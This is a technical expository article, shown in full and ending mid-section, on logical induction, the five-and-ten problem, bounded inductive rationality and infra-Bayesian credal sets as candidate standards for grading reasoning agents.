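Consider a list of digits of π so far out that computing them takes much longer than writing down their positions. Let $\phi_n$ be the sentence "the $n$th digit on the list is a 7". Suppose the market prices $\phi_n$ at 0.2 on day $n$, but only one in ten of these sentences is true. A trader who sells a share receives \$0.20 and has to pay \$1 if the sentence is true, for an average gain of \$0.10 per sale. After the deductive process has settled 1,000 of these sales, the trader has received \$200 and paid out about \$100.

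The trader must limit its open bets, which are its sales of sentences that the deductive process has not yet settled. Suppose it sold a share every day while the digits took longer and longer to compute. With 1,000 open bets, there is a plausible world in which all 1,000 digits are 7s. In that world the trader owes \$1,000 and has received \$200 for the shares, a loss of \$800. The worst plausible loss grows without bound as open bets accumulate, so the trader does not exploit the market even though it wins on average.

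The solution is for the trader to sell one share, wait until the deductive process settles it, and then sell another. Its open bets can never cost it more than \$1. The trader makes far fewer sales this way, but still infinitely many, so its gains have no upper limit.

A trader that waits sells only some of the sentences, and it profits only if 7s are also rare among those. The exact theorem therefore needs a condition on subsequences. Let $t_i$ be 1 if $\phi_i$ is true and 0 if it is false, and let $w_i$ be a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much $\phi_i$ counts. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency $p$ if

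$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\sum_{i\le n}w_i\,t_i}{\sum_{i\le n}w_i}=p$$

for all weights that have an infinite sum and that an efficient, continuous rule can compute from the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the deductive process eventually settles every sentence in such a sequence, and an efficient algorithm can write the sentences down, then $P_n(\phi_n)$ converges to $p$. If the price were above 0.1 by some fixed margin on infinitely many days, a seller would exploit the market. If it were below 0.1 by such a margin, a buyer would.

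The theorem applies to π only if its digits really are this hard to predict. Yuan noted in 2016 that mathematicians had not even proved that π is normal, i.e. that every block of digits occurs as often as it would in a random sequence. For any particular digit, the price of 0.1 is temporary and moves towards 0 or 1 once the deductive process has settled the digit.

### Finding prices that a trader cannot beat

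The algorithm sets prices based on what traders will do, which itself depends on the prices. For example, a trader might buy one share of the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 0.6" if the price is below 0.6 and otherwise sell one. If the price is below 0.6, the sentence is true and the trader has bought it. If the price is 0.6 or more, the sentence is false and the trader has sold it. The trader gains more than \$0.40 at any price.

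The continuity rule excludes this trader and allows only traders whose orders change gradually with the price. For example, a trader could buy one share below 0.5, sell one above 0.7, and order $10\,(0.6-p)$ shares at any price $p$ in between, where a negative number means a sale. At 0.6 it orders nothing, so it gains nothing.

With many sentences, the order for one can depend on the prices of the others, and the algorithm has to find all the prices together. The proof that suitable prices exist uses an adjustment rule. Let $T_\phi(p)$ be the number of shares of $\phi$ that the trader orders when the list of prices is $p$. The rule adds this number to the price of $\phi$ and cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

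$$p_\phi\;\mapsto\;\max\bigl(0,\min(1,\;p_\phi+T_\phi(p))\bigr).$$

At a price of 0.55, the trader above orders half a share, so the rule adds 0.5 to the price and caps the result, 1.05, at 1. The rule leaves a price of 0.6 unchanged. Repeating the rule is a poor way to find this price, since from 1 it jumps to 0 and then back to 1. But some list of prices must stay fixed, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which applies to any continuous rule that maps a cube into itself. The rule is continuous because the trader's orders are.

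At a fixed point, the trader buys shares in a sentence only if their price is \$1 and sells them only if their price is \$0. A share is always worth between \$0 and \$1, so the trader cannot profit in any world.

The fixed point may involve irrational prices, so the algorithm searches through lists of rational prices instead. On day $n$ it stops at the first list from which the trader's order gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in every world. An order mentions only finitely many sentences, so the algorithm can check every combination of their truth values. On day 10 the limit is about \$0.00098, and a price of 0.6001 would meet this limit for the trader above, who would sell a thousandth of a share and gain at most \$0.0006. The trader's gains over all days add up to less than \$1.

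### Combining all the traders

This method defeats one trader, but the criterion covers every efficient trader, so the algorithm combines them all into one. Simply adding their orders together could fail because one trader's unlimited losses might cancel another's unlimited gains.

To prevent this, the algorithm gives traders budgets and scales down any order that could take a trader's losses beyond its budget in a plausible world. For example, suppose a trader with a budget of \$5 is already down \$3 in some plausible world, and its next order could lose another \$4 there. It has only \$2 left in that world, so the algorithm halves the order. Any trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so a large enough budget never restricts its orders.

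The algorithm lists all efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. If a program has not produced a valid strategy by its limit, it makes no trade that day. The combined trader contains a copy of trader $k$ for every whole-dollar budget $b$, with weight $2^{-k-b}$, and trader $k$ starts on day $k$. The combined trader's total loss is at most

$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1}2^{-k-b}\,b=2\text{ dollars}.$$

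If any efficient trader exploited the market, the combined trader would exploit it too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains and lose at most \$2 on everything else. But the algorithm sets each day's prices to keep the combined trader's gains below \$1, so no efficient trader exploits the market. A computable logical inductor therefore exists for every deductive process, although the algorithm is far too slow to use.

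The weights resemble those in Solomonoff's prior, which also sums over an infinite list of candidates and gives later ones less influence. But each of Solomonoff's candidates predicts the data, whereas a trader can profit without predicting which sentences are true. If $\phi$ costs \$0.30 and "not $\phi$" costs \$0.50, a trader can buy both for \$0.80 and be sure of receiving \$1, whatever $\phi$ means.

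### Convergence and coherence

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists twelve properties that a good reasoner about logic should have. Logical inductors have two of them by design, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten follow. Most of the proofs show that some efficient trader could exploit a market that lacked the property. The theorems below assume that the deductive process eventually captures all the consequences of a consistent theory, such as Peano arithmetic.

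The price of every sentence converges to a limit, written $P_\infty(\phi)$. If a price kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy one share at the low price, sell it at the high price and repeat. It would gain \$0.20 each time and never hold more than one share.

The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. Every theorem has a limiting price of 1, and every refutable sentence has one of 0. If $\phi$ and $\psi$ exclude each other, the limiting price of "$\phi$ or $\psi$" is the sum of their limiting prices. The prices on any given day may break all these rules.

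A sentence that the theory can neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose its price fell towards 0. A trader could buy one share for at most \$0.50, another for at most \$0.25, another for at most \$0.125, and so on. It would spend at most \$1 in total but accumulate shares without limit. Since the theory never refutes the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which each share is worth \$1.

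For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic becomes confident by day $n$ that no proof of a contradiction has $f(n)$ or fewer symbols. Yet its limiting price for the general law, "Peano arithmetic is consistent", stays below 1, because the theory cannot prove that sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also approach certainty in a general law as it checks all the instances, as some philosophers and logicians have wanted.

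### Learning patterns before they are proved

Logical inductors can assign accurate probabilities to sentences before the deductive process proves or disproves them. This property is more useful than coherence in the limit, which is easy to achieve on its own. At least when the theory settles every sentence, a reasoner could achieve coherence in the limit by assigning each sentence probability 0 until it found a proof, and then probability 1.

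Suppose an efficient algorithm writes down a sequence of theorems, $\phi_1,\phi_2,\ldots$. Then $P_n(\phi_n)$ converges to 1, even if the delay between day $n$ and the proof of $\phi_n$ grows arbitrarily fast. If the price were below 0.9 infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy one share, wait for the proof and gain at least \$0.10. This result does not give a day by which the prices become accurate.

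For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs at once. Each claim "on input $n$ the output is 0, 1 or 2" is a theorem, because running the program proves it. The market comes to price these claims near 1 before anyone runs the program on those inputs. The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" also come to add up to about 1, even while the market has no good way to choose among them.

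This guarantee covers patterns that an efficient trader can use, and how much of mathematical judgement that includes is debatable. In the comments on Yuan's article, David Corfield objected that mathematicians' confidence in conjectures depends heavily on analogies between different fields. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replied that if some efficient procedure turns such analogies into accurate predictions, a trader can use it, and the market must become at least as accurate. Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies can be written as two matching lists of sentences. The theorem supports Benson-Tilsen's reply, but only if the mathematician's insight is an efficient procedure that makes repeated predictions.

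### Calibration

A reasoner is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the sentences to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are true. Suppose an efficient algorithm generates sentences that the theory can prove or disprove, one for each day, and the market gives infinitely many of them a probability near 0.8 on their day. If the proportion of true sentences among those converges, it converges to about 0.8.

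The proportion of true sentences may not converge. For example, suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on, and each group is all true or all false depending on a digit of π that is hard to predict. The sensible price for each sentence is 0.5. If the first three groups are false and the fourth is true, 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the fifth group is false, the proportion falls to 9%. Here the theorem guarantees only that the proportion returns close to the market's price infinitely often, and the reasoner can look badly calibrated for long stretches in between.

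A reasoner can also easily fake calibration by pricing some sentences it knows to be true at 0.8 to offset its mistakes on others. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result about any subsequence of sentences that an efficient, continuous rule can select using the market's prices. If the average difference between price and truth on that subsequence converges, it converges to zero. This rules out persistent overpricing of any recognisable type of sentence.

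### Beliefs about its own beliefs

A logical inductor is computable, so a theory that can describe computer programs can also describe the market's prices. The sentences the market prices therefore include some about its own prices. Suppose an efficient algorithm generates claims of the form "on day $n$ the price of $\phi_n$ is between 0.6 and 0.8". The market's day-$n$ prices for these claims approach 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones, except when the price of $\phi_n$ is very close to 0.6 or 0.8.

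The exception prevents a contradiction. Let $\chi_n$ be the sentence "on day $n$ the price of $\chi_n$ is below 0.6". A price near 1 would make the sentence false and a price near 0 would make it true, so any confident price would be wrong. Instead, the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ converges to 0.6, ending up so close that no efficient trader can profit by betting on which side of 0.6 it falls. The program that prints the opposite of AIXI's guess poses a similar problem. A logical inductor can reason about such a program because it can settle on an intermediate price.

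Logical inductors also come to trust their future prices. Very roughly,

$$P_{\text{now}}\bigl(\phi\mid P_{\text{later}}(\phi)>p\bigr)\;\gtrsim\;p.$$

Today's probability for $\phi$, on the assumption that next year's price for $\phi$ will be above 0.95, is at least about 0.95, even if today's price is low. The exact theorem uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one, because the sharp version fails for some sentences. One exception is the sentence "next year's price for this sentence is below 0.5". If next year's price is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so today's probability for it on that assumption should be low.

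### Comparison with Solomonoff's prior

Logical inductors can also predict observations. Add symbols $b_1,b_2,\ldots$ to the language, one for each bit that a sensor might record, and let the theory contain no information about them. The limiting price of "$b_1$ is true, $b_2$ is false and $b_3$ is true" then acts as a prior probability for the bits 101. Write $P_\infty(x)$ for the limiting price of any finite string $x$ in this sense. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a constant $C>0$ such that, for every $x$,

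$$P_\infty(x)\;\ge\;C\,M(x),$$

where $M$ is Solomonoff's prior. This is what it means for $P_\infty$ to dominate $M$. It follows that Solomonoff's error bound also holds for $P_\infty$, with a different constant. Because $P_\infty$ is coherent, it also has none of the missing probability that $M$ gives to the sequence stopping.

The result applies to the limiting prices, and the prices on a given day need not dominate anything. No algorithm can compute the limiting prices exactly. They are limit-computable, meaning an algorithm can produce guesses that converge to them but cannot determine when the guesses are close.

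In the other direction, $M$ does not dominate $P_\infty$. Some bit sequences assign a truth value to every arithmetical sentence in a way that is consistent with Peano arithmetic. $P_\infty$ gives the set of all these sequences positive probability, but $M$ gives it probability zero. Otherwise, a computer running random programs could produce one of them with positive probability, which logicians have proved impossible.

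## Can logical induction grade an agent?

Logical induction can't grade an agent as it stands. It is a standard for beliefs that doesn't cover actions or goals, and the obvious ways of adding decisions have problems. Even as a standard for beliefs, it has a serious flaw. Whether a market is a logical inductor depends only on its behavior in the infinite long run, so no real record can show whether it is one, because every real record is finite.

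### Which of AIXI's defects it repairs

Logical induction's clearest gain over AIXI is that it doesn't assume unlimited computation. Unlike AIXI, a logical inductor can assign sensible probabilities to the last six digits of the trillionth prime before anyone calculates them. The last digit of a large prime must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, which leaves 400,000 possible six-digit endings. After enough similar questions, an inductor would give each ending a probability of about 1 in 400,000, provided no fast method predicts them. But it has no way to determine whether the calculation is worth doing. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't direct its effort towards questions that matter for a decision.

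Logical induction partly addresses dualism. An inductor can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities and about other programs. For example, *Math for AI safety* considers an agent that meets an unfamiliar program and must estimate, before any proof is available, how likely the program is to cooperate. But the theory doesn't describe the reasoner's place in the world. The inductor's probabilities affect only the traders' money, and it receives theorems from a deductive process that nothing in the world can damage.

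Unrealizability is less of a problem for a logical inductor than for AIXI, because a trader can correct one mistake in the prices without modeling the whole world. Prior dependence remains, since two inductors that list the traders in different orders can disagree for a long time about an open question, and forever about one that the theory cannot settle. An inductor has no reward to forge, but it also cannot choose between actions, because it has no goal.

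Some researchers doubt that beliefs about logic belong in a theory of action. They argue that if reasoning about logic helps an agent, it will increase the agent's rewards, so a theory of learning from rewards already covers it. Others reply that rewards are often too scarce to learn from. For example, someone who has just read the rules of chess can improve by working through positions in their head before playing a game.

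### The five and the ten

The natural way to build an agent from a logical inductor fails. Such an agent would use the inductor to estimate the reward from each action, then take the action with the highest estimate. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) credits Garrabrant with pointing out why this doesn't work.

Suppose that every day an agent chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. Market prices imply an expected payoff of $5 for the five. They give the ten only a 5% chance of paying anything, so its expected payoff is $0.50. The agent takes the five and gets $5, as predicted, and nobody sees what the ten would have paid.

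A trader can't profit by correcting the mistake while the agent keeps taking the five. Suppose "the agent takes the ten" costs $0.02 and "the agent takes the ten and gets $10" costs $0.001, which is where the 5% comes from. A trader who knows better can buy one share of the longer sentence and sell 0.05 shares of the shorter one, at no net cost. If the agent took the ten, the trader would gain $0.95. Because the agent takes the five, both sentences are false and the trader gains nothing, even if it repeats the bet every day.

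Both prices are close to the correct value of zero. If the longer sentence cost $0.019, the prices would be about as accurate, but their ratio would give the ten a 95% chance of paying. The criterion pushes both prices towards zero but doesn't determine their ratio.

A logical inductor can lead the agent to take the five every day from some point on. To build such an inductor, we give most of the starting wealth to a trader that bets against the ten. That trader never loses money, because the agent never takes the ten. The trader has the same effect as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, which stop AIXI from trying the action that would correct its belief.

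This case is easy to fix because the agent can prove from the rules of the game that taking the ten pays $10. It is enough to require the market's prices to be consistent with everything already proved. But agents usually can't prove what their actions will lead to, so they have to learn it from experience.

### Forced exploration

A more general fix is to make the agent try every action occasionally. The agent takes any action whose market probability falls below some small number $\varepsilon$. Bets about the ten then pay out repeatedly, their prices become accurate, and the agent learns to take the ten on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of days.

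Exploration is risky because some actions are dangerous. An agent that makes a decision every minute and explores each action 1% of the time will take even the worst action about 14 times a day.

A less obvious problem is that exploring an action may not show what happens when the agent takes it deliberately. Suppose the agent keeps the bill it takes and also receives $100 times the probability the market assigned to its taking the five. With 1% exploration, an agent that otherwise always takes the five earns about $104 a day, and one that otherwise always takes the ten earns about $11. But the market can't predict which days the agent will explore, so the bonus on those days is the same for either bill. The ten therefore always looks $5 better, so the agent ends up taking it and earning about $11 a day.

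Exploration also fails to help when the agent should act on what it would have done in other circumstances. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin toss and then takes either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. On heads, it also receives $100 if a reliable predictor forecasts that it would have taken the $5 on tails. Always taking the $10 earns $10, while taking the $5 on tails and the $10 on heads earns $57.50 on average. But once the agent has seen tails, the $10 is worth $5 more, and once it has seen heads, its choice no longer affects the bonus, so it takes the $10 both times.

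A Bayesian agent could solve this by choosing a complete policy under the prior it held before the toss. A logical inductor has no comparable prior, because its early prices are poor guesses.

### Training inductors on actions not taken

In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen proposes giving each trader a possible action as input. The trader returns the trades it would make if the agent took that action, and the market produces a separate list of prices for every action. The agent then takes the action with the best expected outcome according to its prices. Afterwards, the algorithm scores traders only on the trades they submitted for the action the agent took.

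That last step leaves the original problem in place. A trader that predicts correctly about taking the five but absurdly about taking the ten keeps its money as long as the agent takes the five. Benson-Tilsen calls the scheme a natural baseline and expects it to suffer from spurious counterfactuals, which are false predictions about what other actions would lead to that the agent's own choices prevent it from testing.

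The underlying difficulty is that if a deterministic agent takes the five, "the agent takes the ten" is a false mathematical statement. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with Fermat's last theorem. In 1993 a mathematician could explain what would follow if the theorem were false, such as the existence of certain unusual elliptic curves. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, assuming it is false lets you derive anything, including 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues think an inductor's what-ifs are probably reasonable before a proof is found, but they have no theorem that guarantees this.

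### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid what-ifs by using only the rewards that the agent receives. In each round $t$, their agent chooses from a finite list of options and gives an estimate $e_t$ of the reward $r_t$ it is about to get, where both numbers lie between 0 and 1. It competes with a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward $h_t$. The agent is boundedly rational if it meets two conditions:

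- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** Suppose a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent must then have tested it by following its recommendation in some set of rounds $M$, and the hypothesis must have failed badly. Its record,

$$\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-h_t),$$

must fall below every limit as $T$ runs through the rounds in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent.

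To apply this to the two bills, we count $10 as a reward of 1 and consider the hypothesis "take the ten and expect 1". Taking the ten yields 1 in every test, as the hypothesis predicts, so the hypothesis's record never drops below zero. The agent can therefore estimate less than 1 in only finitely many rounds. Since it must not overestimate, it must earn 1 on average, so it takes the ten in nearly every round.

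The same argument proves more generally that if an efficient program can always find an option with reward at least $L_t$, and can compute $L_t$, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of $L_t$. A similar result covers options whose rewards are unpredictable. For example, if an agent must repeatedly choose between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a distant binary digit of π, it learns to take the 0.6, provided the digits are as hard to predict as they seem.

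Estimates are necessary because comparing policies by their average rewards can mislead. Suppose that in each round the agent picks one of several numbers and receives that number as its reward. Always picking the largest is the best policy. But if the agent tests that policy mainly in rounds where every number is small, the policy may have a lower average than a worse one tested in rounds with larger numbers.

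The main existence theorem shows that an algorithm can meet the criterion for any computable list of hypotheses with a common time limit, using only slightly more time than the hypotheses do. The algorithm runs an auction in each round. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. In round $n$, hypothesis $i$ also receives an allowance of, for example, $1/(n\,i^2)$. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so one that has lost all its money eventually gets another chance.

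This wastes far fewer rounds than exploring at a fixed rate. Suppose one hypothesis always predicts a reward of 1 but yields 0, while a reliable rival bids 0.5. Even if the bad hypothesis is first on the list, its allowance lets it win only about 30 of the first million rounds, whereas an agent that explores 1% of the time spends 10,000 rounds exploring. But in a world with traps, a single win by a bad hypothesis can ruin the agent. The theory also counts only the reward in the current round, so an agent that refuses to pay $1 today to get $100 tomorrow can still meet its standard.

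*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes the main results on logical inductors and on these agents as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices leave no easy profits.

### Rewards that depend on the choice

Oesterheld and colleagues designed their theory partly for problems in which the value of an option depends on what the agent chooses. In one of their examples, option A always pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in that round and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew the value of both options would also know its own choice, and would then want to choose differently. A boundedly rational agent learns that A pays 0.5 and that B pays 0 whenever the agent chooses B, so it chooses A.

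No deterministic agent can have low regret in this game if regret is measured against the reward the other option would have given. Choosing A misses a reward of 1, and choosing B misses 0.5.

Minimising regret can also lead an agent to earn the least possible reward. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the reward depends on a prediction of the agent's choice between options C and D. If the agent takes C with probability $p$, C pays $1/4+p/2$ and D pays $p/4$ more. Always taking C earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while always taking D earns 0.25, the lowest possible reward, with no regret. A boundedly rational agent learns to take C, at least if the predictor also foresees the rounds in which the agent is only testing a hypothesis.

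When two such agents interact, the criterion determines much less about the outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two boundedly rational agents can converge to almost constant cooperation. But their theorem also allows many other outcomes, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself against the worst opponent.

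### Actions as beliefs that come true

Work in 2026 tries to find actions and goals among an inductor's beliefs instead of adding them from outside. Suppose a motor moves a robot's arm left whenever the price of "the arm moves left" is above 0.5. The inductor will learn that this sentence comes true when its price is above 0.5. On this account, an action is a belief that comes true because the predictor holds it, and a goal is a statement that the predictor considers likely and that depends on such beliefs. This would place the agent inside its own model of the world. But the definition of an action is too broad, since a bank's published forecast of a panic might cause the panic without being an action in the ordinary sense.

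The essay *a case for llms as self predictors* takes a related view of language models, as systems that seek to minimise prediction error. A commenter replied that treating actions as predictions does not avoid a difficulty that also affects learning from rewards.

Another proposal is that the agent that always takes the five-dollar bill may simply prefer it. The order in which the algorithm lists its traders determines which bill the agent takes, so that order may represent the agent's preferences. This may be a useful way to describe an agent whose goals nobody knows, but it can't be used to grade an agent that was meant to earn money, because any mistake could count as a preference. Both ideas are still proposals, without the theorems that would make them a standard.

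### Why the criterion cannot rank finite records

The main objection to logical induction as a grading standard comes from a theorem about logical inductors. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, a logical inductor would still be one if we set every price to 0 on the 23rd day, or on each of its first million days.

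A trader can gain only a limited amount on any one day, so finitely many bad days can't give it unlimited gains. The changed prices might also affect its later trades, but another trader could store those prices in a table and make the same later trades in the original market.

The criterion therefore cannot rank any two real systems. A system that assigned absurd probabilities to its first million sentences may still be a logical inductor, while one that assigned perfect probabilities may fail the criterion by giving every sentence 0.5 from then on. Bounded inductive rationality has the same flaw, because changing finitely many choices and estimates, with everything else held fixed, does not affect long-run averages.

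There is also no computable formula that gives, for each theorem and each margin of error, a deadline after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. If there were, we could test any sentence by searching for a proof while watching for a price outside one of the margins after its deadline. We would always find one or the other, because the price of a sentence that is not a theorem has a limit below 1. A computer could then decide which sentences are theorems, which logicians have proved impossible.

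Solomonoff's theory is more useful than logical induction for grading an agent, because the length of the program that generates a sequence limits his predictor's total error on it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory of logical inductors gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs.

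### Measuring profits over a finite period

A defender could reply that we should measure how much money traders make from a system over a fixed period. We would choose a list of traders, let them trade at the system's stated probabilities for $N$ days, and compute

$$\text{Score}=\sum_k w_k\,G_k,$$

where $G_k$ is trader $k$'s gain and $w_k$ is how much that trader counts. A lower score is better. This does rank finite records, and it can detect some mistakes on questions that nobody can answer yet, such as probabilities for $\phi$ and "not $\phi$" that don't add up to 1.

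But the ranking depends on which traders and budgets we choose. Suppose two forecasters, Ann and Ben, each price two sentences a day for 1,000 days. One sentence is a theorem, and the other says that some remote digit of π is a 7, which is true on 100 of the days. Ann prices the theorems at 1 and the digit sentences at 0.15. Ben prices the theorems at 0.90 and the digit sentences at 0.10. One trader buys a share of every theorem, and another sells a share of every digit sentence.

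Budgets matter because money stays tied up until a question is settled. Suppose each digit comes out the next day but each proof takes 100 days. With a budget of $9 and no reinvestment of gains, the theorem trader can hold only ten of Ben's shares at a time. It buys about 100 shares over the period and gains about $10.

| Traders that count | Ann's loss | Ben's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Digit trader only | $50 | $0 |
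| Theorem trader only | $0 | $100 |
| Both, with no budget limits | $50 | $100 |
| Both, with $9 each | $50 | about $10 |

We can't avoid the choice by counting every possible trader equally. For any finite test, some trader has all the answers stored in a table, and it would take money even from a forecaster who sensibly gave each digit sentence a probability of 0.1. Borrowing the weights from the logical induction algorithm would make the grade depend on the arbitrary order of its list of traders. Those weights halve with each place on the list, so moving a trader from 3rd to 23rd would divide its weight by about a million. The Legg-Hutter measure similarly depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine.

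A finite score is also harder to construct for choices than for beliefs. A grader could look for hypotheses that predicted more reward than the agent earned, but the record contains rewards only for the options the agent took. If an agent has taken the five a thousand times, its record provides no evidence about the ten, and the grader would have to run the environment again to find out the reward for taking the ten.

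## How does infra-Bayesianism work?

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory of learning and decision-making for agents that can describe only part of their world. Each hypothesis states some regularity and leaves everything else open, and the agent plans for the worst case the hypothesis allows. A logical inductor can also learn a pattern without modelling the whole world, but it has no goals to act on.

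### Hypotheses about part of the world

Suppose an agent watches an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule a computer could follow. A person would soon notice the pattern in the even bits. A Bayesian agent can't adopt "the even bits are 0" as a complete hypothesis, because each of its hypotheses must also give probabilities for the odd bits. If the agent can compute all its hypotheses, none of them is true. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy said that such an agent is in effect certain that the world is easy to compute, and that this certainty is a mistake.

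False hypotheses can cause errors that more data doesn't correct. Suppose an agent assumes that it is watching a coin with an unknown bias, but the tosses actually come as 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. By the end of each long run, about two-thirds of all tosses so far have landed on the same side as that run. The agent therefore gives that side a probability of about 2/3 just before the tosses switch to the other side, and it repeats this mistake at the end of every run.

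The harm can be worse if something in the world predicts the agent. Suppose Bob faces two unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no. A predictor picks one question, and Bob can answer it or decline. He gains \$1.10 if he is right and loses \$1 if he is wrong. Bob assumes the predictor's pick doesn't depend on how he would answer. Under that assumption, one answer to whichever question he gets has at least a 50% chance of being right, so he expects to gain at least five cents and always answers.

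But the predictor knows the true answers and foresees Bob's, and it picks a question that Bob will get wrong if there is one. Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to assume how the predictor chooses questions. Whatever answers the agent plans to give, the predictor might always pick a question the agent will get wrong, so the agent declines.

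### Credal sets and the maximin rule

In the simplest version of the theory, each hypothesis is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. The agent believes that the true distribution is in the set but assigns no probabilities to the set's members. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

For example, if an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and we know only that at most 25 are red, the credal set contains every distribution that gives red a probability of at most 0.25. "Convex" means that every mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so a worst member always exists.

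The lower expectation of a reward $f$ is its expected value under the worst member of the credal set $C$:

$$\underline{E}_C[f]=\min_{\mu\in C}E_\mu[f].$$

A bet that pays \$1 if the ball is black has a lower expectation of \$0.75, and the same bet on red has a lower expectation of \$0. Together the two bets are certain to pay \$1, but their lower expectations add up to only \$0.75. Under a single probability distribution, the expectations of the two bets would always add up to \$1. The maximin rule selects the policy with the highest lower expectation.

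These ideas are older than infra-Bayesianism. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of sets of probabilities to work by the philosopher Isaac Levi in 1980 and the statistician Peter Walley in 1991. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if following the maximin rule with some set of distributions. Kosoy told Filan that the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is connecting such sets with the theory of agents that learn from rewards.

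A common objection is that the worst case is always terrible. You might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but that is no way to choose a policy. Kosoy's reply is that the agent has many hypotheses and an ordinary prior over them. If hypothesis $i$ has weight $w_i$ and credal set $C_i$, the agent maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\min_{\mu\in C_i}E_\mu[f].$$

Suppose the agent gives 95% to "the game works as usual" and 5% to "anything can happen, including a meteor strike". Under the second hypothesis, every policy has a worst-case reward of zero. Each policy's total is therefore 0.95 times its reward in the usual game, and the meteor doesn't affect the choice. But if the agent put both possibilities into one credal set, the worst case would always be the meteor, and every policy would tie at zero. The agent's choice therefore depends heavily on which possibilities it averages over and which it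 leaves open, and the maximin rule doesn't determine that division.

Another objection is that the agent could just as well evaluate actions by the best member of each set as by the worst. Kosoy answers that only the worst case gives a guarantee. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected reward is at least the lower expectation.

### Forecasting with incomplete models

Kosoy first used credal sets for prediction alone, in *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017). The paper calls a convex set of distributions over infinite sequences an incomplete model. For example, the incomplete model "every even bit is 0" contains every distribution that gives this statement probability 1. The paper constructs a forecaster for any countable list of incomplete models that meet certain technical conditions. With probability 1, its predictions converge to agreement with every model on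 the list that is true of the sequence.

The method resembles logical induction. The forecaster's probabilities are market prices, and each incomplete model has gamblers whose bets are profitable on average if the model is true. Kusum points out that when the next observation is a single bit, a closed convex set of distributions is an interval of probabilities. Suppose a model's interval for the probability of a 1 is 0.6 to 0.8. If the market's price for a 1 is 0.5, a gambler buys a share and gains at least 0.1 on average under every distribution in the interval. At a price of 0.9 the gambler sells instead. At 0.7 no bet is sure to be profitable on average, so the gambler waits. If the price stayed outside the interval by a fixed margin, the gambler could become rich while risking only a limited amount.

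This also shows why the sets must be convex. Suppose a model allowed only probabilities from 0 to 1/4 and from 3/4 to 1. At a price of 1/2, buying loses on average if the probability is low, and selling loses on average if it is high. So the gambler could not profit from this price, even though the model rules it out. For convex sets of any dimension, the Hahn-Banach theorem guarantees a suitable bet whenever the prices are outside the set.

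A forecaster of this kind learns the pattern in the even bits because someone included that pattern in its list of models. Proving that Solomonoff's predictor also learns it takes a difficult theorem. An incomplete model can also specify that the even bits are random with a fixed bias, while leaving the odd bits arbitrary. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* reports that nobody knows whether Solomonoff's predictor learns the bias in this case.

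### Why the update rule needs an offset

Credal sets alone are also not enough for an agent to revise its beliefs as it acts. Suppose an agent is uncertain between two probability measures and will observe either A or B. A has probability 0.9 under measure 1 and 0.1 under measure 2. If the agent observes B, it receives a reward of 1. If it observes A, it can choose a safe option with a reward of 0.5 or a bet with a reward of 1 under measure 1 and 0 under measure 2.

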